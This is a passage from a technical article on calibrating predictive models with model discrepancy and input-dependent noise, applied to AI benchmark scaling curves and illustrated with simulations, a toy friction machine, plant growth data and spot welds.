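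Ordinary least squares, which skips the smoothing, also converges to θ* if the inputs are a random sample from the stated distribution, but it is less precise than L2 calibration unless the predictor is exactly right. By chance, a sample may contain too many tasks of lengths at which the predictor is too low, and least squares will then shift θ to fit them. L2 calibration can correct this imbalance because its second step averages over the stated distribution instead of the sample. That advantage depends on a smooth relation between length and success. If tasks of equal length differ greatly, their individual deviations act as extra noise in the first step, and rerunning the same tasks does not average them out.

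Gu and Wang object that the first step discards whatever the predictor gets right. This loss matters most when data are scarce. With six observations and very little noise, Overstall and McGree obtained an L2 estimate of 3.636 for the slope, against the correct 3.565.

L2 calibration also has no immediate Bayesian version. Overstall and McGree built one by replacing the log-likelihood with a multiple of the squared-error loss, but the multiplier is arbitrary and affects the answer. In the same example, a multiplier of 1 gave an average slope of 2.93, because the prior, centred on zero, pulled the estimate down. A multiplier of 500 gave a narrow distribution that almost excluded the correct value. They therefore developed rules for setting the multiplier from the data, which gave a multiplier of 17.8 and an average slope of 3.585.

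### Restricting the discrepancy

Instead of separating the two steps, an analyst can keep Kennedy and O'Hagan's likelihood and change the prior on δ. The statistician Matthew Plumlee did this in 2017 using a property of θ*. At the minimum of the average squared error, the derivative with respect to θ is zero, so

∫ [∂f(x, θ*)/∂θ] δ(x) dF(x) = 0,

where F is the stated distribution of inputs. Mathematicians say that the discrepancy is orthogonal to the predictor's gradient. For the straight line with uniform inputs, the gradient is x and the condition is ∫ x δ(x) dx = 0. If one discrepancy satisfies this, adding cx changes the integral by c/3 and breaks the condition. The cancellation in the table is no longer available.

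To impose the condition, Plumlee replaces the kernel with

k_θ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − g(x)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(x′),

where, writing h(ξ) for the gradient ∂f(ξ, θ)/∂θ,

g(x) = ∫ h(ξ) k(x, ξ) dF(ξ) and G = ∬ h(ξ) h(ξ′)ᵀ k(ξ, ξ′) dF(ξ) dF(ξ′).

This is the usual formula for updating a Gaussian process on an observation. Here the "observation" is that the integral in the condition equals zero. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Sung and colleagues use this kind of discrepancy in their method for unequal noise.

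Gu and Wang pointed out that the orthogonal method's condition also holds at maxima and other local minima of the squared error, because the derivative is zero there too. They tested the predictor sin(θx) + x on data from x cos(3x/2) + x. The squared error had its lowest point at θ ≈ 1.88, another minimum at 0.26, and maxima at 1.06 and 2.62. The orthogonal method's likelihood peaked at all four. The squared error normally has only one such point if the predictor is linear in its parameters, but it may have several if the predictor is a logistic curve. An analyst can check for them by plotting the squared error across the plausible values of θ.

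Gu and Wang's own proposal, the scaled Gaussian process, makes large discrepancies less probable without forbidding any. Let Z = ∫ δ(x)² dx. When the input region has volume 1, they multiply the prior probability of each discrepancy curve by a factor proportional to exp(−λZ/(2s²)). A larger λ favours smaller discrepancies, and λ = 0 restores the original method. If the analyst approximates Z using N points, the result is again a Gaussian process, with kernel

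k_z(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k_C(x)ᵀ (K_C + (s²N/λ) I)⁻¹ k_C(x′).

k_C(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the N points, and K_C is the matrix of kernel values between the points. The penalty has the same effect on the prior as N imaginary measurements of the discrepancy, all equal to zero and each with noise variance s²N/λ.

In the four-input example, with all the constants estimated from the data, the ordinary Gaussian process gave θ = 6.6 and the scaled one gave 2.6. Their held-out errors were almost identical with the correction (0.00028 and 0.00027) but very different without it (20 and 0.84). The scaled process greatly improved the estimate of θ without making predictions worse, but 2.6 is still well above 2.24. Gu and Wang set λ to half the number of observations and acknowledge that how to choose it in general is an open question.

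### When the parameter has a true value

All of these remedies estimate the value of θ that fits best, or one near it. If θ is a physical constant, that value may be wrong. Suppose that in the straight-line example the true slope is 4 and the predictor omits the effect x sin(5x). Then ∫ x δ(x) dx is −0.145. Orthogonality requires this integral to be zero, so it rules out the correct combination of slope and discrepancy, and L2 calibration converges to a slope of 3.565 as the data grow.

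In a similar example from Gu's software paper, the data come from 3.5 exp(−1.7x) + 1.5, with three repeats at each of ten inputs. The predictor is 5 exp(−θx) plus a constant, so its starting amplitude is wrong. Fitting this predictor without a discrepancy gave a 95% interval for θ of about 2.26 to 3.93, which excludes the true decay rate of 1.7 because a faster decay helps to compensate for the wrong amplitude.

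Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, conclude that modelling the discrepancy corrects predictions within the range of the data, but that recovering the true parameters requires realistic prior knowledge about the discrepancy. They illustrate this with a simple example and argue that it holds generally for models based on scientific mechanisms. In the straight-line example, an analyst who knows that the omitted effect becomes negligible relative to x as x approaches zero can infer that the true slope is the limit of ζ(x)/x at zero, which is 4. A generic smoothness assumption does not supply this information, which comes from understanding the mechanism.

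*Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models* (Myhill, Martinez and Russcher, 2026) uses prior knowledge about the parameter as well. It replaces θ with θ⁰ + κ(x), where θ⁰ is an expert's best estimate and κ(x) is a correction that can vary with the input. Gaussian-process priors shrink both κ and δ towards zero unless the data support a departure. The method also removes from δ any part that a constant change in the parameters could produce.

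This is attractive if a parameter really does vary between inputs, but it adds another source of confounding. In the straight-line example with θ⁰ = 4, κ(x) = sin(5x) with no discrepancy reproduces the truth exactly, and so does a constant κ of −0.435 with a discrepancy orthogonal to x. The choice between them depends on the shrinkage settings.

Myhill and colleagues' tests do not show that their new method is better than Kennedy and O'Hagan's original. They generated data from a formula with two parameters and a known discrepancy, cos(x). When the parameters were constant, the error in the estimated discrepancy, as a fraction of its range, was 1.3 for the new method and 0.2 for the original. When the parameters varied, the errors were 1.2 and 0.53. Myhill and colleagues say the original method fit the observations almost perfectly because it over-fitted, and they describe its parameter estimates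 as imprecise and inaccurate. But over-fitting does not explain why the original method also came closer to the true discrepancy. They searched more than 1,000 combinations of prior settings for these test problems and concede that the identifiability problem remains.

### What θ means for an AI predictor

Unlike physical constants, most parameters of AI predictors cannot be measured independently of the curve that contains them. If performance does not follow a power law exactly, for example, a scaling exponent only describes the power law that fits best over some range of training compute.

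The same is true of a time horizon if it is defined as the task length at which a fitted logistic curve crosses 50%. For example, suppose an AI model truly passes 70% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. We fix the curve's steepness so that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 2.7 with each doubling of length, which leaves the horizon as the only parameter to fit. If the benchmark has equal numbers of tasks of each length, the horizon that minimizes average squared error is 2.0 hours. If it has nine 16-hour tasks for every one-hour task, that horizon is 5.8 hours, even though the AI model is the same.

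The measure of distance also matters, as Tuo and Wu note. For the equal mix, maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a logistic curve, gives a horizon of 2.9 hours, compared with 2.0 for squared error. Squared error gives more weight to tasks whose predicted success rate is near 50%, where moving the horizon changes the prediction most.

An analyst who wants to quote such a parameter therefore has to state the distribution of tasks and the measure of distance. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (Wong, Storlie and Lee, 2014) includes the distribution in its definition of the best fit. By default, it uses the distribution from which the inputs came, because it assumes the experimenter chose that distribution to reflect what matters. A benchmark's mix of lengths may instead reflect which tasks were easy to write. The analyst can then reweight the squared errors to match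 the tasks of interest. Wong and colleagues estimate θ by least squares, then fit a smooth curve to the residuals. This procedure, L2 calibration and the orthogonal discrepancy all suit a parameter that is a summary. The scaled process is a reasonable compromise for someone who also wants good corrected predictions, provided the conclusions hold when λ changes.

"Time horizon" can also mean the task length at which the AI model's true success rate, averaged over tasks of that length, is 50%. This second meaning avoids the problem because it is a property of ζ. It exists even if the logistic form is wrong, and it does not depend on the number of tasks at each length, though it can change with the kind of tasks. An analyst can read it from the corrected curve m(x), which Kennedy and O'Hagan's original method estimates adequately if the benchmark has enough tasks near the 50% crossing. The same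 method is adequate for an analyst who only wants to predict scores within the tested range and does not need θ itself.

A few parameters of AI predictors do have true values. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks have scoring scripts that reject every answer. Even a perfect AI model then cannot exceed a 95% success rate, and a predictor might include this ceiling as a parameter. The best-fit ceiling could be well below 95% if lowering it compensates for a wrong shape elsewhere in the curve. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's advice applies here, and someone can obtain the outside knowledge by inspecting the scripts and counting the broken ones, then set the ceiling before calibrating the other parameters. Myhill and colleagues' approach would also make sense, with the ceiling found by inspection as θ⁰. Their approach is harder to justify for a scaling exponent, where the "best estimate" would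 usually come from fitting the same imperfect formula to earlier AI models.

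## Theory: estimating noise that differs between tasks

The likelihood in the previous section treats each cell's noise variance r(x_i) as known. In practice the analyst has to estimate it, often from a handful of runs. This estimate affects how much of the gap between predicted and observed scores counts as discrepancy, and how strongly each task influences the fitted θ.

### Too few runs

The simplest estimate is the sample variance s_i². With five pass/fail runs it can take only three values: 0 if all five runs agree, 0.2 if one differs from the rest, and 0.3 if they split three to two. In the earlier case of a 95% success rate, the correct variance is 0.0475. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero 77% of the time and at least four times too large the rest of the time.

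A noise estimate of zero is the most harmful. In the Gaussian-process calculation, r = 0 treats the cell's true success rate as known exactly, so five passes in five runs would force the corrected curve through 100% at that task.

Stochastic kriging, Ankenman, Nelson and Staum's Gaussian-process method for noisy simulators, uses sample variances in this way. According to Sung and colleagues, its inventors recommend at least 10 runs per input, while Wang and Haaland (2017), in *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging*, recommend at least five. For normally distributed noise, the sample variance from R runs has a standard deviation of √(2/(R − 1)) times the true variance, which is 71% for five runs and 47% for ten. Pass/fail tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% need many more runs. At a true success rate of 95%, ten runs all pass 60% of the time, giving a variance estimate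 of zero, and it takes 59 runs to bring that probability below 5%.

The runs need not be spread evenly across inputs. In simulations with 72 runs in total and a noise variance that rose steadily across the inputs, Wang and Haaland compared equal numbers of runs per input with numbers chosen to make r(x)/R nearly constant. The unequal allocation had a lower average worst-case squared error in all 21 comparisons, for example 0.116 compared with 0.197. To choose such an allocation, an evaluator needs a rough idea of the noise beforehand, perhaps from a few pilot runs.

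### Pooling with a second Gaussian process

If similar tasks have similar noise, an analyst can combine their sample variances. With five runs on each of fifty tasks that have the same normal noise, the analyst can estimate its variance to within about 10%, compared with 71% from one task alone. But the noise also changes from task to task, and the analyst doesn't know how quickly.

Goldberg, Williams and Bishop, in *Regression with Input-dependent Noise*, handled this by giving the noise its own Gaussian process. They write r(x) = exp(z(x)) and put the process on z, the logarithm of the variance, because a variance must be positive and a Gaussian process can take any value. There are then two unknown functions, the curve and its noise level, and the method alternates between them:

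1. Given the current noise levels, draw a curve that is plausible in light of the data. This step has an exact formula.
2. Given that curve, redraw the log-variance at each input in turn. The neighbouring inputs suggest a value, and the sampler accepts or rejects it according to how well it accounts for the squared residual there.
3. Repeat many times, and average the predictions over the draws.

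In a test on 60 points from a sine curve whose noise standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the estimated noise closely followed the true noise. The method estimated the noise without replicates, using the residuals around a fitted smooth curve, which works only if the fitted curve is close to the true one.

The sampling is also slow. Binois, Gramacy and Ludkovski (2016), in *Practical heteroskedastic Gaussian process modeling for large simulation experiments*, replaced it with maximisation and took advantage of replicates. Their method has one latent value per cell. Collect these values in a vector u. Up to a common scale factor, the log-variances are

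log r = C (C + gA⁻¹)⁻¹ u,

where C holds the correlations between the noise levels of different cells, A is a diagonal matrix of run counts, and g sets the amount of smoothing. Because g is divided by the number of runs, cells with more runs undergo less smoothing.

The software first fits a Gaussian process with constant noise and uses the logarithm of each cell's mean squared residual as the starting value for u. It then adjusts u, g and the constants of both kernels together to maximise a joint likelihood. Binois and colleagues prove that g is zero at the maximum, because the Gaussian-process prior on u already keeps the noise levels smooth. The extra smoothing from g therefore only helps the search reach the maximum. Finally, the software compares this fit with the constant-noise fit and returns the one with the higher likelihood.

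Sung and colleagues use the same noise process for calibration, with the predictor as the mean and an orthogonal discrepancy.

### Why replicates make the calculation cheaper

With N runs in total, the covariance matrix of the individual scores has N rows and N columns, and inverting it takes on the order of N³ operations. But all the runs in a cell have the same covariances with every other cell, so most of the matrix is repetition. The Woodbury identity, an algebraic rule for inverting matrices with this kind of structure, reduces the problem to a matrix with one row per cell. For n cells, the likelihood of all the runs becomes

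log L_runs = log L − ½ Σ_i [(R_i − 1) log(2π r_i) + log R_i + (R_i − 1) s_i²/r_i],

where log L is the log-likelihood of the averages from the previous section. Computing log L takes on the order of n³ operations, and computing the averages and sample variances takes N more.

For one AI model and one prompt in Zhou's data, n is 99 and N is 495, so the largest term shrinks by a factor of 125. The textbook example in *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* has 100 inputs and up to 50 runs of each. Fitting took 163 seconds with the full matrix and 0.03 seconds with the reduced one, and the estimates were the same.

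In this formula, the sum over cells contains neither f nor δ, and on its own it would set each r_i equal to s_i². The term log L depends on the residuals, so errors in the predictor can affect the noise estimate. A cell with a single run adds nothing to the sum, so its noise estimate depends entirely on its residual and its neighbours.

But assuming constant noise can distort the fitted curve. The textbook chapter fits a constant-noise process to acceleration measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes, which have little noise before the impact and much more afterwards. The curve wiggles too much before the impact, and the chapter suggests this may be because the fit treated the later noise as signal.

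### Pass/fail scores

Pooling by task length works less well for pass/fail scores. An AI model might pass one hour-long task 50% of the time and another 99% of the time. The variances are then 0.25 and 0.01, but a smooth r(x) gives both tasks the same value in between. Such differences are common in practice. When Zhou fitted a beta distribution to each AI model's success rates, both parameters were far below 1, which means that the rates cluster near 0 and 1. The pooled variance is then too high for most tasks and much too low for the few on which the AI model is inconsistent.

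An analyst can instead treat the number of passes in cell i as binomial. The cell's true success rate p_i then determines the noise variance, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate a separate noise function.

A prior on p_i makes the problem of small samples manageable, though it doesn't remove it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a Dirichlet prior, which for pass/fail scores is a beta distribution, to get estimates and intervals for each task in closed form. With a uniform prior, five passes in five give an expected noise variance of 0.107 instead of zero. A prior concentrated near 0 and 1, with both parameters equal to 0.1, gives 0.016. The analyst can estimate the prior from the other tasks.

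The main danger is setting p_i equal to the prediction f_i as a shortcut. The binomial likelihood then treats every run as independent evidence about the predictor, even though all the runs in a cell share the same departure from it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case of this error in comparisons of two AI models. If every rerun gives identical answers, reruns add no information, but a test that counts them as new data can produce an arbitrarily small p-value.

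Repeated judgments by AI graders show how large the effect can be. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) compared the number of correct judgments per item with a binomial distribution that used a single overall accuracy. The binomial has one peak, but the observed counts had two, one near none correct and the other near all correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimated graders' error rates from repeated judgments and checked the estimates against human labels. The binomial version underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. On one benchmark, its intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial version's.

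### The beta-binomial, and discrepancy under another name

In a beta-binomial, each cell draws its own success rate from a beta distribution centred on the prediction, and all of its runs share that rate. A concentration parameter κ sets how close the rates stay to the prediction. The variance of a cell's average is

Var(ȳ_i) = [f_i(1 − f_i)/R_i] × [1 + (R_i − 1)/(κ + 1)].

When κ is very large, this is close to the ordinary binomial variance. Otherwise it levels off at f_i(1 − f_i)/(κ + 1) as the number of runs grows. In the example of 16 passes in 20 against a prediction of 95%, κ = 10 raises the standard error from 4.9 points to 8.0, so the 15-point gap is 1.9 standard errors instead of 3.1.

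If the runs are independent once the cell's success rate is fixed, the binomial part of the spread is the only noise. The extra spread comes from differences between each cell's success rate and the prediction, which would remain after a thousand more runs. At the best-fit parameters, these differences are discrepancy by definition, in a form that is unrelated from one task to the next. They are noise only if the success rate itself shifts between batches of runs, for example because a server is slow on some days. Software usually describes the extra spread as overdispersion or as correlation between runs, which makes it sound like noise.

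The two readings lead to different predictions for a task that has already been run. Suppose κ = 10 and the task passed 16 of 20 runs, where the curve predicts 95%. If the departure from the curve is stable, the expected success rate in the next batch is about 85%, between the observed 80% and the curve's 95%. If every batch draws a fresh rate, the best guess is still 95%. An analyst can distinguish the two readings by running the task again on another day. For a task nobody has run yet, both readings lead to the same prediction, so an analyst who only wants to predict new tasks doesn't have to choose between them.

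*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, shows how easily run-to-run noise and model discrepancy can be confused. Its formula gives each system one strength and each vulnerability one difficulty. Allowing beta-binomial spread improved the expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a fit predicts left-out data, by more than 100 units, and *HoF-Bench* concludes that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. This is true relative to the fitted rates, but a system that is unusually good at one kind of vulnerability would find those repeatedly, and a single strength per system cannot represent this. A related study that *HoF-Bench* describes fitted three factors instead of one. At least some of the extra spread could therefore be model discrepancy rather than run-to-run noise.

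The beta-binomial also doesn't account for errors that similar tasks share. Suppose an AI model's true success rate is ten percentage points below the prediction on each of 100 one-hour tasks. The beta-binomial models these as 100 independent deviations, so fitting it shifts θ with high confidence. A Gaussian process can model them as a single error in the curve at one hour. An analyst can include both a smooth discrepancy for the error that similar tasks share and a separate deviation for each task.

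### Why weighting by the noise can bias θ

After estimating the noise, an analyst can give noisy tasks less weight by using weighted least squares, which divides each squared residual by the noise variance r(x_i). This weighting is the most precise if the predictor has the right form. Otherwise, the estimate generally converges to the wrong value. Sung and colleagues proved this by treating weighted least squares as maximum likelihood under a wrong model, though a direct argument is shorter.

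Draw n tasks independently from the stated distribution of inputs and run each R times. Let g_i(θ) = ζ(x_i) − f(x_i, θ). The weighted estimate minimises

(1/n) Σ (ȳ_i − f(x_i, θ))²/r(x_i) = (1/n) Σ g_i(θ)²/r(x_i) + (2/n) Σ ε̄_i g_i(θ)/r(x_i) + (1/n) Σ ε̄_i²/r(x_i).

As n grows, the middle term on the right goes to zero because the noise averages zero. The last term goes to 1/R, which doesn't depend on θ. Only the first affects where the minimum falls, so under the usual regularity conditions the estimate converges to

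θ′ = the value that minimises E[(ζ(X) − f(X, θ))²/r(X)].

The best-fit value θ* minimises the same expression without r(X). To compare them, write h for the derivative ∂f/∂θ at θ*. The definition of θ* implies E[hδ] = 0, so the slope of the weighted error at θ* is

−2E[hδ/r] = −2 Cov(hδ, 1/r).

The slope is zero if the predictor is exactly right, because δ is then zero everywhere, or if r is constant. When the predictor is wrong and the noise differs between tasks, the covariance can be zero only by coincidence or through some symmetry. Otherwise the weights move θ away from θ*, towards values that fit the less noisy tasks.

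For example, take two tasks with true success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, and a predictor that gives the same constant, c, for both. With equal weights the best constant is 0.70. The noise variances are 0.09 and 0.25, so inverse-variance weighting gives

c = (0.9/0.09 + 0.5/0.25)/(1/0.09 + 1/0.25) = 12/15.11 = 0.794.

More runs don't help, because averaging R runs divides both variances by R and leaves the ratio of the weights at 2.8 to 1. With 1,000 runs of each task, the analyst would report 0.794 with a standard error of 0.008, which is more than 11 standard errors from the best-fit value.

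The weights go wrong because they treat noise as the only reason for a residual. Long (2015), in *A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors*, studied weights of the form 1/(σ² + Δ), where σ² is the noise variance and Δ reflects how wrong the predictor is. He estimates Δ from squared residuals minus the noise variance, much like the noise-corrected residual described earlier. In the two-task example, the mean squared discrepancy is 0.04, and using it for Δ gives the following constants:

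| Runs per task | Weights R/r | Weights 1/(0.04 + r/R) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.794 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.704 | 0.700 |

When the weights include Δ, more runs per task close the gap, because the noise becomes small relative to the discrepancy and the weights become nearly equal. But at 20 runs per task, some bias would remain no matter how many tasks the benchmark had.

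Long derived these weights for a different purpose. He mainly considered noise that is unrelated to the input, such as when a telescope measures more precisely on some nights than others. Inverse-variance weighting is then unbiased in large samples but can be less precise than ignoring the noise, because a few very exact measurements dominate the fit. He estimated the periods of 238 variable stars by fitting a sine wave to 20 brightness measurements of each. He found the right period for 46% of the stars with inverse-variance weights and 58% with equal weights.

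When the noise depends on the input, Long notes that a fit with equal weights still converges to the right answer. His simulation fits a straight line to x² for x between 0 and 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 at the lowest inputs, 0.1 in the middle and 1 at the highest. The best line has a slope of 1, but inverse-variance weighting converges to about 0.75 because it makes the line follow the flat part of the curve near zero, where the noise is smallest. Long advises fitting with and without weights and comparing the results.

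### Binomial maximum likelihood

An analyst who never chooses any weights may still be using them. Setting the derivative of the binomial log-likelihood to zero gives

Σ_i R_i h_i (ȳ_i − f_i)/[f_i(1 − f_i)] = 0, where h_i = ∂f(x_i, θ)/∂θ.

Least squares with the same run counts gives the same condition without the denominator. So maximum likelihood also weights each residual by the inverse of a noise variance, but it calculates that variance from the prediction. In the two-task example, both tasks have the same prediction, so their weights are equal and the estimate is 0.70.

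The weights matter when predictions differ between tasks. Suppose the predictor gives a rate of θ for an easy task and θ/2 for a hard one, and the true rates are 0.9 and 0.6. Least squares gives θ = 0.960. Weighting by the true inverse variances gives 0.926, and binomial maximum likelihood gives 0.921. Both are closer to 0.9, the value that fits the easy task alone. The time-horizon estimates in the previous section differed for the same reason.

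Maximum likelihood converges to the parameters that give future passes and failures the highest average log-probability. This is a sensible definition of "best", but it differs from minimizing the average squared gap.

### When a wrong curve looks like unequal noise

Model discrepancy can also be mistaken for noise. Suppose graders give partial credit, and the noise variance is 0.01 on every task. A predictor is right for short tasks but off by 20 points on long ones, too high on some and too low on others. With one run per task, the squared residuals average 0.01 on short tasks and 0.05 on long ones. An analyst who attributes all of this to noise concludes that long tasks are five times noisier. Inverse-variance weighting then gives each long task a fifth of the weight of a short one, although the predictor most needs correcting on long tasks.

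Sung and colleagues point out that most standard tests for heteroscedasticity assume a correct mean curve and may falsely detect unequal noise if it is wrong. They cite one exception, by Lee in 1992, which can detect only a linear form of unequal noise. In their own test, they fit the discrepancy and the noise process together, then check whether all the latent noise values could be zero. The discrepancy can absorb a smooth error in the curve, but in the example above the errors change sign from one long task to the next, and with only one run per task such errors look just like noise.

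Replicates resolve the question because the scatter within a cell doesn't depend on the curve. With two runs on each of 50 short and 50 long tasks, the pooled sample variance would be about 0.010 for each group, with a standard error of 0.002 if the noise is normal. The analyst would see that the noise is the same for both groups and that the extra error on long tasks comes from the predictor.

A joint fit doesn't give this protection automatically. If most cells have one run and a few have two, the noise estimate still comes mostly from the residuals. The analyst can check by estimating the noise from the within-cell scatter alone and comparing it with the fitted r(x). If r(x) is much higher than the within-cell estimate for some kinds of task, it probably includes discrepancy.

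## Simulations and laboratory data where the methods can be checked

Researchers can test a calibration method by specifying a process with known parameters, simulating noisy observations of it and comparing the fitted parameters with the true ones. In laboratory data the true parameters are unknown, but the noise and the discrepancy are real.

### A machine with friction

O'Hagan's toy machine, which turns effort into work, comes from a longer study by Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan. The true process is

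ζ(x) = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x),

where x is the effort, and the predictor is the straight line βx. Friction is negligible at very low effort, so the true value of β is 0.65, the slope of the curve at the origin. At x = 4, friction reduces the output from 2.6 to 2.17.

When O'Hagan fitted the line without a discrepancy term, the estimated slope depended on the range of the inputs. Unlimited observations would give a slope of 0.605 for inputs between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for 0.1 to 4, and 0.529 for 2 to 6. More data again only increased confidence in a wrong value. For inputs between 2 and 6, the true slope was 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and 17 with 91.

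Adding a Gaussian-process discrepancy with a generic prior made the posterior distribution of β much wider, and it no longer closed in on a false value as data accumulated. But it still missed 0.65, and more data did not make it more precise. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, set Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan's average estimates beside those from a method of their own:

| Assumption about the discrepancy | 31 observations | 61 observations |
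|---|---|---|
| Generic Gaussian process | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Gaussian process with realistic constraints | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Averages zero over the whole range, 0.2 to 4 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Averages zero from 0.2 to 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |

The best-fit slope for this range is 0.566, so the generic prior gave a worse estimate of the true slope than least squares would. It also missed the best-fit slope, as expected from Tuo and Wu's theory.

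The realistic prior uses some knowledge about friction to constrain the discrepancy, which has zero value and zero slope at x = 0 and negative slope at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. As in the earlier straight-line example, the conditions at zero tie β to the slope of the true curve at the origin. The estimates came within about 0.01 of the true value, though they were no closer with 61 observations than with 31.

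Li and Xiong's method needs less knowledge, because it fixes only the average discrepancy over some range. For a straight line, assuming an average of zero means choosing the slope that makes the area under the line equal the area under the true curve. This works better at low effort, where friction matters less. Doubling the data changed neither estimate, because the assumption determines the value the estimate approaches. The method recovered the true slope of 0.650 when they supplied the correct average, but they needed to know the true slope to calculate that average.

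Knowing where a predictor fails has also helped with larger problems. *Bayesian model-data comparison incorporating theoretical uncertainties* (2025) builds such knowledge into the discrepancy prior and reports better parameter estimates for a falling ball and for simulated collisions of heavy atomic nuclei. The improvement can be modest, though. Nuclear TALENT's *Example*, an online teaching text, describes a collision analysis with a known answer. Once the data included two measures of particle flow, the analysis without a discrepancy term gave intervals for a measure of viscosity that were very narrow and completely inconsistent with the truth. With a discrepancy term, the 95% intervals still missed the truth over most of the temperature range.

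### Combining an orthogonal discrepancy with unequal noise

Sung and colleagues combined Plumlee's orthogonal discrepancy with the latent noise process of Binois and colleagues. The likelihood of the cell averages has the form given earlier, with the orthogonal kernel in K. The noise variance is r(x) = νλ(x), where ν is a scale shared by the noise and the discrepancy. The software approximates the integrals in the orthogonal kernel by sampling many inputs from the stated distribution and computing the predictor's gradient at each. It then maximises a joint likelihood as Binois and colleagues do, with θ as an additional unknown. The orthogonal kernel depends on θ, so K changes with θ. A large-sample approximation based on the curvature of the log-likelihood gives a confidence interval for θ.

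### Simulations with a known best fit

In Sung and colleagues' first simulation, the true process is ζ(x) = exp(x/10) sin x, with x uniform between 0 and 2π. The predictor is

f(x, θ) = ζ(x) − √(θ² − θ + 1) (sin θx + cos θx).

Sung and colleagues simulated five observations at each of eight equally spaced inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 + 0.2(x − π)², which is 0.01 in the middle of the range and about 2 at the ends. No value of θ removes the discrepancy between the model and the process. The best-fit value, about −0.179, leaves a root-mean-square discrepancy of 0.58, for a process that ranges from about −1.6 to 1.2.

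They illustrate the methods on one such dataset. The last column below is calculated from the formulas above and measures how far the uncorrected predictor is from the true process at each estimate.

| Method | Estimate of θ | Root-mean-square gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares | −0.278 | 0.78 |
| Kennedy–O'Hagan with constant noise | 0.267 | 1.13 |
| Combined method | −0.173 | 0.58 |
| Correct best fit | −0.179 | 0.58 |

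Weighted least squares went wrong for the reason given in the previous section. With the true variances, the two inputs nearest the middle would carry about 98% of the total weight, and that weighting alone moves the minimum to about −0.24. The constant-noise fit also produced unreasonably wide prediction intervals, because it used a single variance for both the low-noise middle and the noisy ends.

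Sung and colleagues then repeated the simulation 100 times with five methods. One was weighted least squares. The other four cover every combination of constant or unequal noise with an ordinary or orthogonal discrepancy, so comparing them separates the effect of the noise model from that of the discrepancy model.

| Noise | Discrepancy | Estimates of θ | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted least squares | None | Very biased | Poor |
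| Constant | Ordinary | Less accurate than the combined method | Poor, with intervals too wide |
| Constant | Orthogonal | Nearly unbiased but more scattered | Poor, with intervals too wide |
| Unequal | Ordinary | Far from the best fit | Very good |
| Unequal | Orthogonal (combined method) | Most accurate | Good |

The method with unequal noise and an ordinary discrepancy predicted the process very well but did not recover θ*. Even when the noise is modelled correctly, δ and θ can still compensate for each other, so good predictions did not show that the estimate of θ was accurate. The same was true in Gu and Wang's four-input example.

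The combined method's 95% confidence intervals contained the best-fit value in 92 of the 100 repetitions. This result is consistent with the intended 95% coverage, which would produce 92 or fewer about 13% of the time. It is also consistent with 90% coverage, so the simulation is only a rough check on the intervals.

This example also has the problem that Gu and Wang described. The squared error has a second, shallower minimum at θ = 0.5, where the root-mean-square gap is 0.87 and the orthogonality condition also holds. An analyst who started the search near 0.5 might stop at the wrong answer.

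The second simulation has two input variables and three parameters. The true process is 4x₁ + x₁ sin(5x₂), and the predictor is the plane θ₁ + θ₂x₁ + θ₃x₂, with best-fit values of about 0.50, 4.14 and −1.00. The standard deviation of the noise ranges from less than 0.001 to about 15, while the process stays between 0 and 5. Sung and colleagues used 30 input settings with 2, 5 or 10 replicates of each, and again ran 100 repetitions.

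The combined method estimated all three parameters most accurately, and its estimates improved with more replicates. Both constant-noise methods were roughly unbiased, but their estimates varied much more. An ordinary discrepancy therefore does not always badly bias estimates of θ.

The simulation does not show how an evaluator should divide a fixed number of observations between inputs and replicates. It used 30 inputs throughout, so going from 2 to 10 replicates per input raised the total from 60 observations to 300. Using those 300 observations for two replicates at each of 150 inputs might have worked better, because new inputs provide information about the discrepancy that repeats cannot.

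### Plants and spot welds

Sung and colleagues developed the method for data on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small laboratory plant. A camera measured the area of photosynthetically active tissue at eight times over three weeks, with three to five replicates each time. Plants from three genetic groups each grew under both ambient and high carbon dioxide. The predictor is exponential growth from a starting size of 1, exp(θx), where x is the time in days.

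Both kinds of error changed with time. The scatter among replicates tended to grow, and Sung and colleagues' test rejected constant noise in all six combinations of group and carbon dioxide level (p ≤ 0.02). The exponential curve was also systematically wrong. In one group, the weighted-least-squares curve ran below the average measurements early on and above them later. Pooling the noise estimates across time was valuable because some time points had as few as three replicates.

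For genetically unmodified plants, the estimated growth rate was 0.178 per day in ambient air (95% interval 0.170 to 0.186) and 0.230 under high carbon dioxide (0.220 to 0.239). Nobody has an independent measurement of the best-fit rate, so the data cannot confirm that these intervals are right. All three groups of plants grew faster with more carbon dioxide. In ambient air, the two groups with defects in photorespiration, a process that uses up energy and carbon, grew more slowly than the unmodified plants. This pattern is biologically sensible, but a cruder method might well have found it too.

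The spot-welding data have more replicates but fewer distinct inputs relative to what the analyst wants to learn. In *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction*, Higdon, Kennedy and colleagues analysed the diameters of the 120 aluminium-sheet welds mentioned in the first section, ten at each of 12 settings. Their simulator had one unknown parameter, a multiplier in the formula for electrical resistance where the sheets touch. They could run the simulator only 47 times, so they approximated it with a second Gaussian process. They also assumed constant noise.

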